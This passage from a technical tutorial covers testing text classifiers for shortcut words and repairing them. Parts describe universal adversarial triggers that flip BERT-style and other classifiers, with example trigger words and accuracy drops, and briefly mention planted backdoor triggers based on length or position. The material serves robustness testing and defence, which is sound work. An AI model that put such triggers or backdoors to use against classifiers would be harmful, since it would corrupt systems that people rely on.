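Like the word under test, a control word should fit the sentence and leave the correct label unchanged. The two words should also be about equally common in the training data. A classifier learns little about rare words, so a rare control may have no effect for that reason alone. "Unsatisfied", for example, is probably much rarer in toy reviews than "disappointed".

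Conversely, a classifier may react to a rare word simply because it is unfamiliar. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked at a nonsense phrase that fools film-review classifiers. Its words have an average frequency of 14 in the dataset, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary sentences, though words like "the" must account for much of the second figure. A developer who compares such a phrase with everyday words can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the words themselves.

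The control should also be about equally common in both classes. If "board" is typical of honest toy reviews, appending "board games" to honest reviews will cause no drop, and the comparison will exaggerate the effect of "classic".

One control word is rarely enough. If a sentence has a gap for a noun, a developer can test the top-ranked word alongside 19 random nouns of similar frequency. If the top-ranked word is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop. A developer who tests 40 top-ranked words this way should therefore expect about two to cause the largest drop by chance, even if none differs from its controls.

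In an invented example, the developer takes 1,000 honest toy reviews that the filter classifies correctly and appends "It was a ___ present" to each.

| Word in the gap | Reviews now flagged as spam |
|---|---|
| (left out) | 22 |
| graduation | 26 |
| birthday | 31 |
| Xmas | 205 |
| Christmas | 214 |

Mentioning a present causes a drop of 2 or 3 percentage points, and "Christmas" adds about 18 more. As in the replacement test, a near-synonym like "Xmas" would have hidden the weakness if it had been the only control. Mor and colleagues got large gaps with "back" and "unsatisfied", but a small gap with such a control wouldn't have shown that the classifier was robust.

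### Universal triggers

Mor and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier work on universal triggers, which are short pieces of text that push a classifier towards a chosen class when added to almost any input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a model's gradients to search for triggers. Such a search can try the whole vocabulary, whereas a ranking can contain only words that occur in the documents being explained.

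Their clearest results are for SNLI, an inference dataset in which crowd workers tended to use negation words when writing contradictions. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Adding "championship" led to 98.4% of entailment pairs being classified as neutral.

These weaknesses came largely from the data. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI with the target class and checked where 30 trigger words fell. They reported that 23 of the 30 were above the 95th percentile, including all ten that pushed towards contradiction. They then added the words with the highest PMI without running the trigger search. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut the model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89% to below 4%.

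A developer may therefore find some weaknesses by counting words, without using explanations or gradients. The triggers also reduced the accuracy of a model that the search hadn't used, by an average of 90 points on entailment pairs. We would expect this if the models had learned the same artefacts from the same data.

#### Words that are typical of a class

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) worked without real examples to generate strings of words that a classifier confidently assigned to one class. They then measured how informative each word was in the dataset. Like the entropy-weighted ranking, they used entropy, but they calculated it from how often each label occurs with the word. The words in the generated strings had lower entropy than random words, so they were more typical of particular classes.

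Singla and colleagues also describe the words' PMI as very high. This is true of the examples they list, but the SNLI words averaged only around the 68th to 71st percentile, and random words would average about the 50th. The strings also contain many unremarkable words.

When they added the most effective of these words to real pairs from other classes, the effect depended heavily on the class. The table compares their results with those of Wallace and colleagues for the same type of inference model. It gives the accuracy before any word was added and the range of accuracies after adding different single words.

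| Correct label of the pairs | Words found by search (Wallace and colleagues) | Words typical of another class (Singla and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 89% → 0–2% | 91% → 0–9% |
| neutral | 85% → 1–6% | 88% → 9–83% |
| contradiction | 86% → 73–80% | 79% → 65–71% |

(The text of *MINIMAL* describes the collapse from 91% as happening to contradiction pairs. But 91% is the model's accuracy on entailment pairs elsewhere in the paper, so the table here follows that reading.)

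In both studies, contradiction pairs were much harder to flip. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A single added word can't create that overlap, so the test can't exploit this shortcut. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that no single word can trigger the classifier's weakness.

#### Checking that the label survives

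"Nobody" is a doubtful trigger, because a reader might take the altered sentence as a denial. The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 most effective triggers were negation words such as "nothing", which flip the meaning of the claim. When the search also had to keep the meaning similar, only one of the 18 was a negation word, and the triggers were less effective at fooling the model.

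Sentiment data have the same difficulty. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a small study, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) added "bad", "much" and "characters", three of the most frequent words in negative film reviews, to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 91% to 38%, and to 9% with words found by gradient search. But those words included "sucks" and "lifeless", and many readers would agree that a review starting with them is no longer positive. Singla and colleagues left sentiment data out of this part of their experiment for that reason.

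Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from their search, yet adding a single word still cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 46%. Such lists are incomplete, however. Song and colleagues also excluded a list of sentiment words, but one of their phrases for making positive reviews look negative contains "accident".

Most of these experiments used networks older than BERT, but BERT was vulnerable too. Song and colleagues built phrases to attack an LSTM and tried them on a BERT classifier, whose accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

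### Generating tests from explanations

A more recent approach lets a language model write the test documents. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, studied how well this works. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that shouldn't matter and checking that the output stays the same, so nobody has to label the new text.

They fine-tuned four classifiers on each of three tasks: identifying the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news items, and the type of GitHub issue (bug, enhancement or question). The classifiers ranged in size from DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 500 million. They then took 2,000 examples per task that the models hadn't trained on and altered the correctly classified ones.

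One type of change weakens or removes an influential word, such as turning "superb" into "good". The other inserts a misleading word taken from examples the classifier got wrong. The language model gpt-oss-20b made the changes so that the text stayed fluent. For comparison, Chen and Besenk also used simple rules that deleted a word, added one at the front or inserted one at random.

To discard faulty tests, they required an inference model to find some entailment in both directions between the original and the new text, and they limited how much less natural the new text could be than the original. A change that passed both checks and altered the prediction counted as a verified failure.

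#### Whether explanations beat random choice

The best-performing explanation method was Occlusion, which scores a token by how far the model's output falls when padding replaces it. The table shows verified failures as a share of all generated tests, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and task.

| Change made by the language model | Words chosen by Occlusion | Words chosen at random |
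|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a misleading word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Occlusion did better in 11 of the 12 combinations for weakening or removing words, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). For inserting words, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and Besenk's main finding is that explanation-guided testing produces 2.30 times as many verified failures as simple rules. This ratio appears to be the average of the two Occlusion results (3.70%) divided by the average for the three rules (1.61%). Most of the gain comes from the language model's rewriting. When the language model makes the changes in both cases, choosing words by Occlusion produces only about 12% more failures than choosing them at random.

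This result doesn't contradict Mor and colleagues, because Chen and Besenk took their inserted words from individual misclassified examples, not from a dataset-wide ranking. A word that misled the classifier once may have no effect elsewhere. The result does show why a random baseline matters, since without one the 2.76% would have looked like evidence for the explanations.

#### How many failures are real

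The checks removed most of the apparent failures. Deleting the highest-scoring word changed 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions on film reviews, but only 1.71% still counted as failures after the checks. People also rated 383 altered texts and judged that 94.7% of those that passed the entailment check had kept the correct label.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because failures are rare. If about 5% of the accepted texts have a new correct label, and a good classifier changes its prediction on those, they could account for much of a 4.63% failure rate. The raters seem to have judged altered texts in general, not just the ones that changed a prediction. In one of the paper's own examples, a film's "fresh perspective" becomes a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the altered text scores well above the entailment threshold. A developer should therefore read the failures before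 reporting a failure rate.

Individual failures can still reveal shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Removing "bug" from GitHub issues made one classifier mislabel reports that still contained an error message. "Bug" is a reasonable cue, but a classifier shouldn't need the word when the text describes the fault.

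Someone may also have planted a weakness on purpose. The attributions can reveal a trigger word, but they may miss a trigger based on text length or position, like those that *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates.

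## Repairing the data or the model

The best way to repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut depends on where the shortcut came from. If a flaw in the data caused it, correcting the data is usually best, because this also deals with affected words that nobody has noticed. If better data are unavailable or the cause is unknown, the analyst can change the model instead.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | When it fails |
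|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or relabel faulty records | the training data | checking records by hand | deletion creates a new imbalance |
| Add counterexamples | how strongly a word predicts the label | finding and labelling texts | the new texts stand out in some other way |
| Mask words | what the classifier can read | any useful information in those words | other words reveal the same thing |
| Switch off features | the network's last layer | many human judgements | one feature mixes useful and harmful patterns |
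| Penalise attributions | the training objective | slower training | the penalty also hits genuine cues |
| Stay close to the pretrained model | how far training can move the model | some accuracy on data like the training set | the bias comes from pretraining |
| Reweight groups | how much each example counts | some average accuracy | the groups don't match the shortcut |

Most of these repairs require access to the model or its training. Someone who uses a commercial language model through a prompt can only correct the prompt's examples or mask words in the input.

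### Correcting the records

An analyst can fix some faults with a short script, for example by deleting the template comments from the Wikipedia data, or by cutting phrases like "3 out of 10" from film reviews and keeping the rest of the text. If a program labelled tweets containing "tested positive" as cheerful, people need to relabel them. If the spam labels on the toy reviews actually record whether customers were satisfied, only new labels will help, because any other remedy would still train the classifier to predict satisfaction instead of spam.

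Other faults come from sampling. In the invented spam filter, too much of the spam came from December. The best repair is to collect more honest December reviews. If that isn't possible, the analyst can give the existing ones more weight in training. Out of 100 December reviews, 62 are spam and 38 are honest. To bring the spam share down to the overall 30%, the 38 honest reviews must count as 145, so each gets a weight of 3.8. Reweighting also corrects "Santa" and "snow", which a repair aimed only at "Christmas" would miss.

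Collecting enough counterexamples can take a lot of work. About 498 of the 868 Wikipedia comments with "gay" are toxic. Reducing that share to the overall rate of 9.6% would take about 4,300 more harmless comments containing the word. If the added text all came from encyclopaedia articles instead, the classifier might learn only that "gay" is harmless in formal prose.

The test set needs the same corrections. Otherwise, classifiers that use the shortcut score higher on it, and the repaired classifier looks worse than the old one, as happened with the cleaned newsgroup posts.

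### Masking words

After annotators confirmed which words were shortcuts, Wang and colleagues masked those words in the training texts, the test texts, or both.

Masking during training helped slightly in most tests on a different kind of review. The largest gain in six such transfers was from 71.45% to 72.82% accuracy, for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews and tested on the SST-2 film sentences. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three other transfers, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.2 points in one. Masking only the test texts avoids retraining, but it changed accuracy by at most 0.34 points and lowered it in four of the six transfers.

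They also looked at kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut and that the original classifier got wrong. The new classifier, trained with masking, got 0.24 of them right, which presumably means 24%. But its accuracy on all kitchen reviews with a shortcut stayed at 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected. Retraining without masking would probably also correct some errors and introduce others.

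The results for the surgeon and physician biographies, in which the shortcuts are gendered words such as "she", are harder to interpret:

| Where the words were masked | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.02% | 99.50% | 5.48 | 97.46% |
| Test texts | 92.28% | 96.36% | 4.08 | 94.84% |
| Training texts | 93.26% | 92.40% | 0.86 | 92.66% |
| Both | 94.46% | 99.06% | 4.60 | 97.34% |

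Masking in training nearly closed the gap between women and men, but only by lowering accuracy for both groups, by 7.1 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The smaller gap alone doesn't show this loss of accuracy.

It may still be progress, depending on which women the classifier got wrong. Because the data contain few female surgeons, a classifier that labels every woman a physician would do well on women, and removing that rule would lower accuracy on a test set with the same skew. To find out, we would need separate accuracies for female surgeons and male physicians, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

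Masking the words in both phases restored the accuracy and most of the gap. The classifier could no longer use those words, so either other parts of the biographies reveal gender or the men's biographies are harder to classify for some other reason.

Masking a word can also fail to remove the shortcut. If an analyst replaces only "Christmas" with a mask token in both the training and the test texts, the token will appear mostly in spam, and the classifier can learn from it what it used to learn from "Christmas". Masking other words at random as well makes this less likely.

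### Why removing a shortcut can hurt

A fall in accuracy after a word is removed does not prove that the word was a genuine cue. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even if the word adds no information about the label. The paper analyses a linear model with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

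In their simplest example, two genuine features z₁ and z₂ determine the target y, and a spurious feature s is a mixture of the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. It contains no information about how z₂ affects the target.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it can fit the example with a smaller sum of squared weights by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². But s contains αz₂, so the model now implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight for z₂ is 2, so if α is 2, the model with the spurious feature is exactly right, and removing the feature makes it worse. If α is −2, removing it helps. Removal hurts whenever α is between 0 and 4.

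The effect can differ between groups. Khani and Liang add a third genuine feature, also with a true weight of 2, and let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model that uses s then gets z₂ right and z₃ badly wrong. Removing s therefore hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper has these two groups the other way round, but the arithmetic supports this version.)

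Removing a spurious feature may not help, even if the data is balanced. Khani and Liang prove that removal can either raise or lower the error, however the feature and the label occur together in the training and test data, unless the label is a multiple of the feature. The effect also depends on the genuine features, which a count of words and labels leaves out.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Suppose the model's only training example has one genuine feature and two spurious ones, all equal to 1, and a target of 2. The minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang found the same effect in celebrity photos, where a network that could no longer use hair colour to predict whether someone wore lipstick became less robust to changes in earrings.

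Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy in experiments with convolutional networks, which included toxic comments with identity terms as the spurious feature. The effect varied by group, from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%. A real text classifier is much more complicated than the linear model, so the theory can't predict which groups will lose accuracy, and an analyst has to measure the effect on each group.

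Khani and Liang's remedy is robust self-training, which requires extra unlabelled texts. The original classifier labels these texts, and a new classifier learns from the labels without using the spurious feature. In their experiments, the new classifier was about as accurate on average as the original, and changing the spurious feature no longer affected its predictions. However, the original classifier's mistakes can end up in the new labels.

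### Switching off features

In FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues let people switch off parts of the trained network instead of changing the text. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 internal features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. A word cloud for each feature shows the phrases from the training texts that activate it most.

Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted, or said it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off by multiplying its weights in the last layer by zero. They then retrained only the last layer, using the original data.

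A preliminary experiment tested whether people can judge features this way. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and used workers' ratings to sort the features into three groups of ten. Switching off the best-rated ten reduced performance more than switching off the middle ten, and switching off the worst-rated ten slightly improved the F1 score. In a second task, sorting product reviews into four categories, even the worst-rated ten were slightly useful.

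The main experiments used deliberately imperfect data. These are averages over three networks:

| Task | Features switched off | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | false positive equality difference | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse | 11.3 | false negative equality difference | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Atheism or Christianity, newsgroup posts | 14.3 | macro F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
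| Atheism or Christianity, web pages | 14.3 | macro F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

For the biographies, the differences in error rates between men and women fell considerably but didn't disappear. Most workers had kept some features that responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which reveal both gender and occupation. One annotator then switched off every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word. This reduced the bias further and lowered macro F1 only from 0.950 to 0.933.

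On a dataset of abusive messages, the workers' choices made the gender bias worse. They switched off 12 features but kept those that responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible". This may be because the retrained last layer relied more heavily on these mixed features once others were gone. The stricter rule switched off 18 features and reduced the bias on three of four measures, leaving the fourth about the same. It lowered macro F1 by 4% on this dataset and 1% on a second one.

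The newsgroup result resembles that of cleaning the posts by hand, with a small loss on similar data and a larger gain on web pages. Many features for atheism had responded to the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Gregg. For clothing reviews, the workers switched off six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. This raised the average score on music, mixed-product and restaurant reviews, but less than in the newsgroup task.

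FIND is hard to apply to larger models. The basic version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so ten workers per word cloud would mean 7,680 judgements. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off attention heads instead. A word-impact ranking could also reduce the work, since an analyst who suspects "Keith" could start with the features that respond to that name. FIND also needs word clouds that describe the features accurately. The researchers got less promising results with an LSTM, possibly because its word clouds did not describe its features accurately.

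### Penalising attributions during training

Instead of hiding a word, a developer can train the classifier to be insensitive to it. The standard method, known as "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the output's gradient for each token, and m is 1 for tokens marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. (The original version also penalises large weights.)

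A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a classifier can have a small gradient at "Spielberg" even if its output changes sharply when another name replaces it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient found near the original text. Adv-R4, the version that worked best on text, replaces each marked word with whichever known shortcut word produces the largest gradient and applies the penalty there.

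The test used IMDB film reviews with a planted shortcut. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random.

| Training method for BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Older penalty | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8% | 83.0% |

The standard classifier almost always followed the planted word, so it failed when the word contradicted the review. Adv-R4 corrected most of these errors. Its worst-group accuracy varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points, but less than the older penalty's, which had a standard deviation of 20.

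Deleting both planted words would have removed the shortcut completely, so this test gives no reason to prefer a penalty. A penalty could be more useful when a word is irrelevant in some places and important in others, or when people have marked only part of the data. In Ghitu and colleagues' image experiments, marking 20% of the training examples was enough, and marks that spread onto relevant parts of the image did the most damage. This suggests that a list of shortcut words for text should leave out doubtful ones, even if that makes the list short.

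Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, try to do without a list. During training, their program flags the quarter of tokens with the highest attribution scores in each text and penalises the squares of those scores. However, the method doesn't distinguish shortcuts from genuine cues, such as "terrible" in "a terrible film", which is probably the highest-scoring token in that phrase. The penalty therefore mostly trains the classifier to base its predictions on more words.

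RoBERTa was trained on three kinds of text and tested on a fourth, with eight training runs per setting. The hardest test was moving from film, product and hotel reviews to tweets. The gap is the difference between the F1 score on the training domains and the F1 score on tweets.

| Method | Gap | F1 on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.238 | 0.706 |
| Attribution-guided masking | 0.244 | 0.706 |
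| Fish | 0.247 | 0.707 |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | 0.248 | 0.703 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.264 | 0.688 |

The other four methods try to make the classifier work equally well across domains. The confidence intervals of the best methods overlap. When random tokens replaced the flagged ones, the gap was 0.261. This suggests that the attribution scores may help, but the difference is also small compared with the variation between runs.

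Harkare and colleagues also report a gap of 0.271 for ordinary RoBERTa, but that figure averages over classifiers trained on a single domain. The best of these, trained only on Amazon reviews, scored 0.710 on tweets, slightly above attribution-guided masking trained on three domains. Attribution-guided masking also makes training two to three times slower. On this evidence, analysts who already know which words are shortcuts have little reason to use it.

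### Staying close to the pretrained model

Another repair, which also needs no word list, is to limit how much training can change the language model. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined which words have embeddings close to that of a shortcut word. Before training on Amazon reviews, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". After training on data in which "movie" appeared only in negative reviews, they included "disappointing" and "flawed", because the word had lost much of its ordinary meaning and become a sign of a bad review.

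To prevent this, one version of the method adds a penalty of Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is a model parameter and θᵢ⁰ is its value before training. Another version freezes the language model and trains only the last layer and a set of extra input vectors called a continuous prompt.

Shortcuts were created by removing reviews until "book" occurred only in positive ones and "movie" only in negative ones. The same was done with "people" and toxicity in online comments. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on unbiased test texts that contain at least one of these words.

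| Training method for RoBERTa | Amazon: biased test | Amazon: robust | Comments: biased test | Comments: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Penalise parameter changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Freeze the model, train a prompt | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Retrain the last layer on unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Train everything on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

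The method recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on biased data by 0.4 to 4 points. It does slightly better than retraining the last layer on unbiased data, which a developer may not have. Freezing the whole language model and training only the last layer is too restrictive and gives a robust accuracy of 77.3% on Amazon reviews.

The main results come from shortcuts that predict the label perfectly, which real shortcuts rarely do. Chew and colleagues saw a milder form of the same distortion of meanings with weaker correlations. The method also relies on the pretrained model being a good reference. If "gay" already has hostile associations in that model, staying close to it will preserve them.

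### Reweighting groups

Reweighting requires groups such as "harmless comments that mention Muslims", which people usually have to label. Ravuru and Srivastava use the rules from *UNMASK* to define the groups automatically. With two labels, each true-or-false rule divides the data into four groups. They sample the same number of examples from each group, combine the samples for all the rules that passed their tests, and retrain only the model's last layer.

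They tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments about various identity groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for toxic and one for harmless comments about each of eight identities. For BERT, it rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, although the studies may differ in training details.

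The elaborate rules account for less than a third of BERT's gain. Groups based on single words with high PMI, filtered with the same statistical tests, already reached 68.19%. The rules also produced terms for only six of the eight identities, with none for "male" or "female".

Natural language inference needed a different repair, because retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on one MNLI test set by 3.4 points and didn't make the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava think that retraining the last layer alone can't correct patterns spread over three classes.

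BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set designed to expose reliance on shared words, did rise by 12.58 points to 64.99%, but this came from a method called product of experts, combined with extra weight for rare groups. A small helper model sees only whether each rule is true and predicts the label from that. During training, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

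p(y) ∝ p_main(y) · p_helper(y)

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the rules point to the correct label and the helper gives it 0.9, the combined probability for that label is 0.9 and the example has little effect on the main model's training. If the rules point to the wrong label and the helper gives the correct one 0.1, the combined probability for the correct label is 0.1 and the example has a strong effect. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Developers discard the helper after training.

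The repair that raised accuracy on HANS lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. But guessing gives about 50% on HANS, so BERT improved from barely better than guessing to mediocre. Results also varied by over 4 points between training runs. RoBERTa scored 74.48% on HANS without any repair and gained 4.08 points with it.

Product of experts did worse than last-layer retraining on CivilComments. When the helper used *UNMASK*'s rules instead of high-PMI words, the main model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones for each of the eight identities. Measuring only false positives would make this change look like an improvement.

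### Testing the repair

A repaired classifier needs the same tests as the original, plus a few for side effects. It also helps to retrain the original classifier without the repair, because some predictions change between training runs anyway.

1. Rebuild the ranking with the same documents and settings. The shortcut should have dropped, and any word that has risen sharply is a new suspect. If the repair penalised gradients, use an explanation method that isn't based on gradients, since low gradient scores are what the training aimed for.
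2. Repeat the edits that exposed the shortcut, such as replacing "Christmas" with "birthday", and count the changed predictions.
3. Compute false alarms and misses separately for each group, not just the gap between groups. Check that the gap didn't shrink because everyone did worse.
4. Test on labelled data from another source. Harkare and colleagues measured how much word scores shift between domains, and in none of three versions did the shift predict the loss of accuracy well (the highest correlation was 0.21). A reassuring ranking is therefore no substitute for this test.
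5. Look for a substitute shortcut. Make a list of words that often occur with the old one, such as "gift" and "Santa", and run the replacement test on each. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that a model may rely more heavily on the remaining shortcuts when a repair covers only some of them.

In an invented example, an analyst tries two repairs to the spam filter. One deletes "Christmas" from the training reviews, and the other gives honest December reviews more weight.

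| Test | Original | "Christmas" deleted | December reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by "Christmas" → "birthday", out of 200 | 42 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions changed by "Santa" → "grandma", out of 200 | 14 | 39 | 6 |
| False alarms on honest December reviews | 21% | 19% | 9% |
| Missed spam, all months | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Accuracy on reviews from another shop | 78% | 78% | 83% |

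After "Christmas" is deleted, the filter passes the test designed for that word, but it now relies on "Santa" and still flags almost as many honest December reviews. Reweighting reduces its reliance on both words and works better on the other shop's reviews, but the filter misses slightly more spam. If it misses too much, the analyst could try a smaller weight or collect more honest December reviews, and then rerun all the tests.
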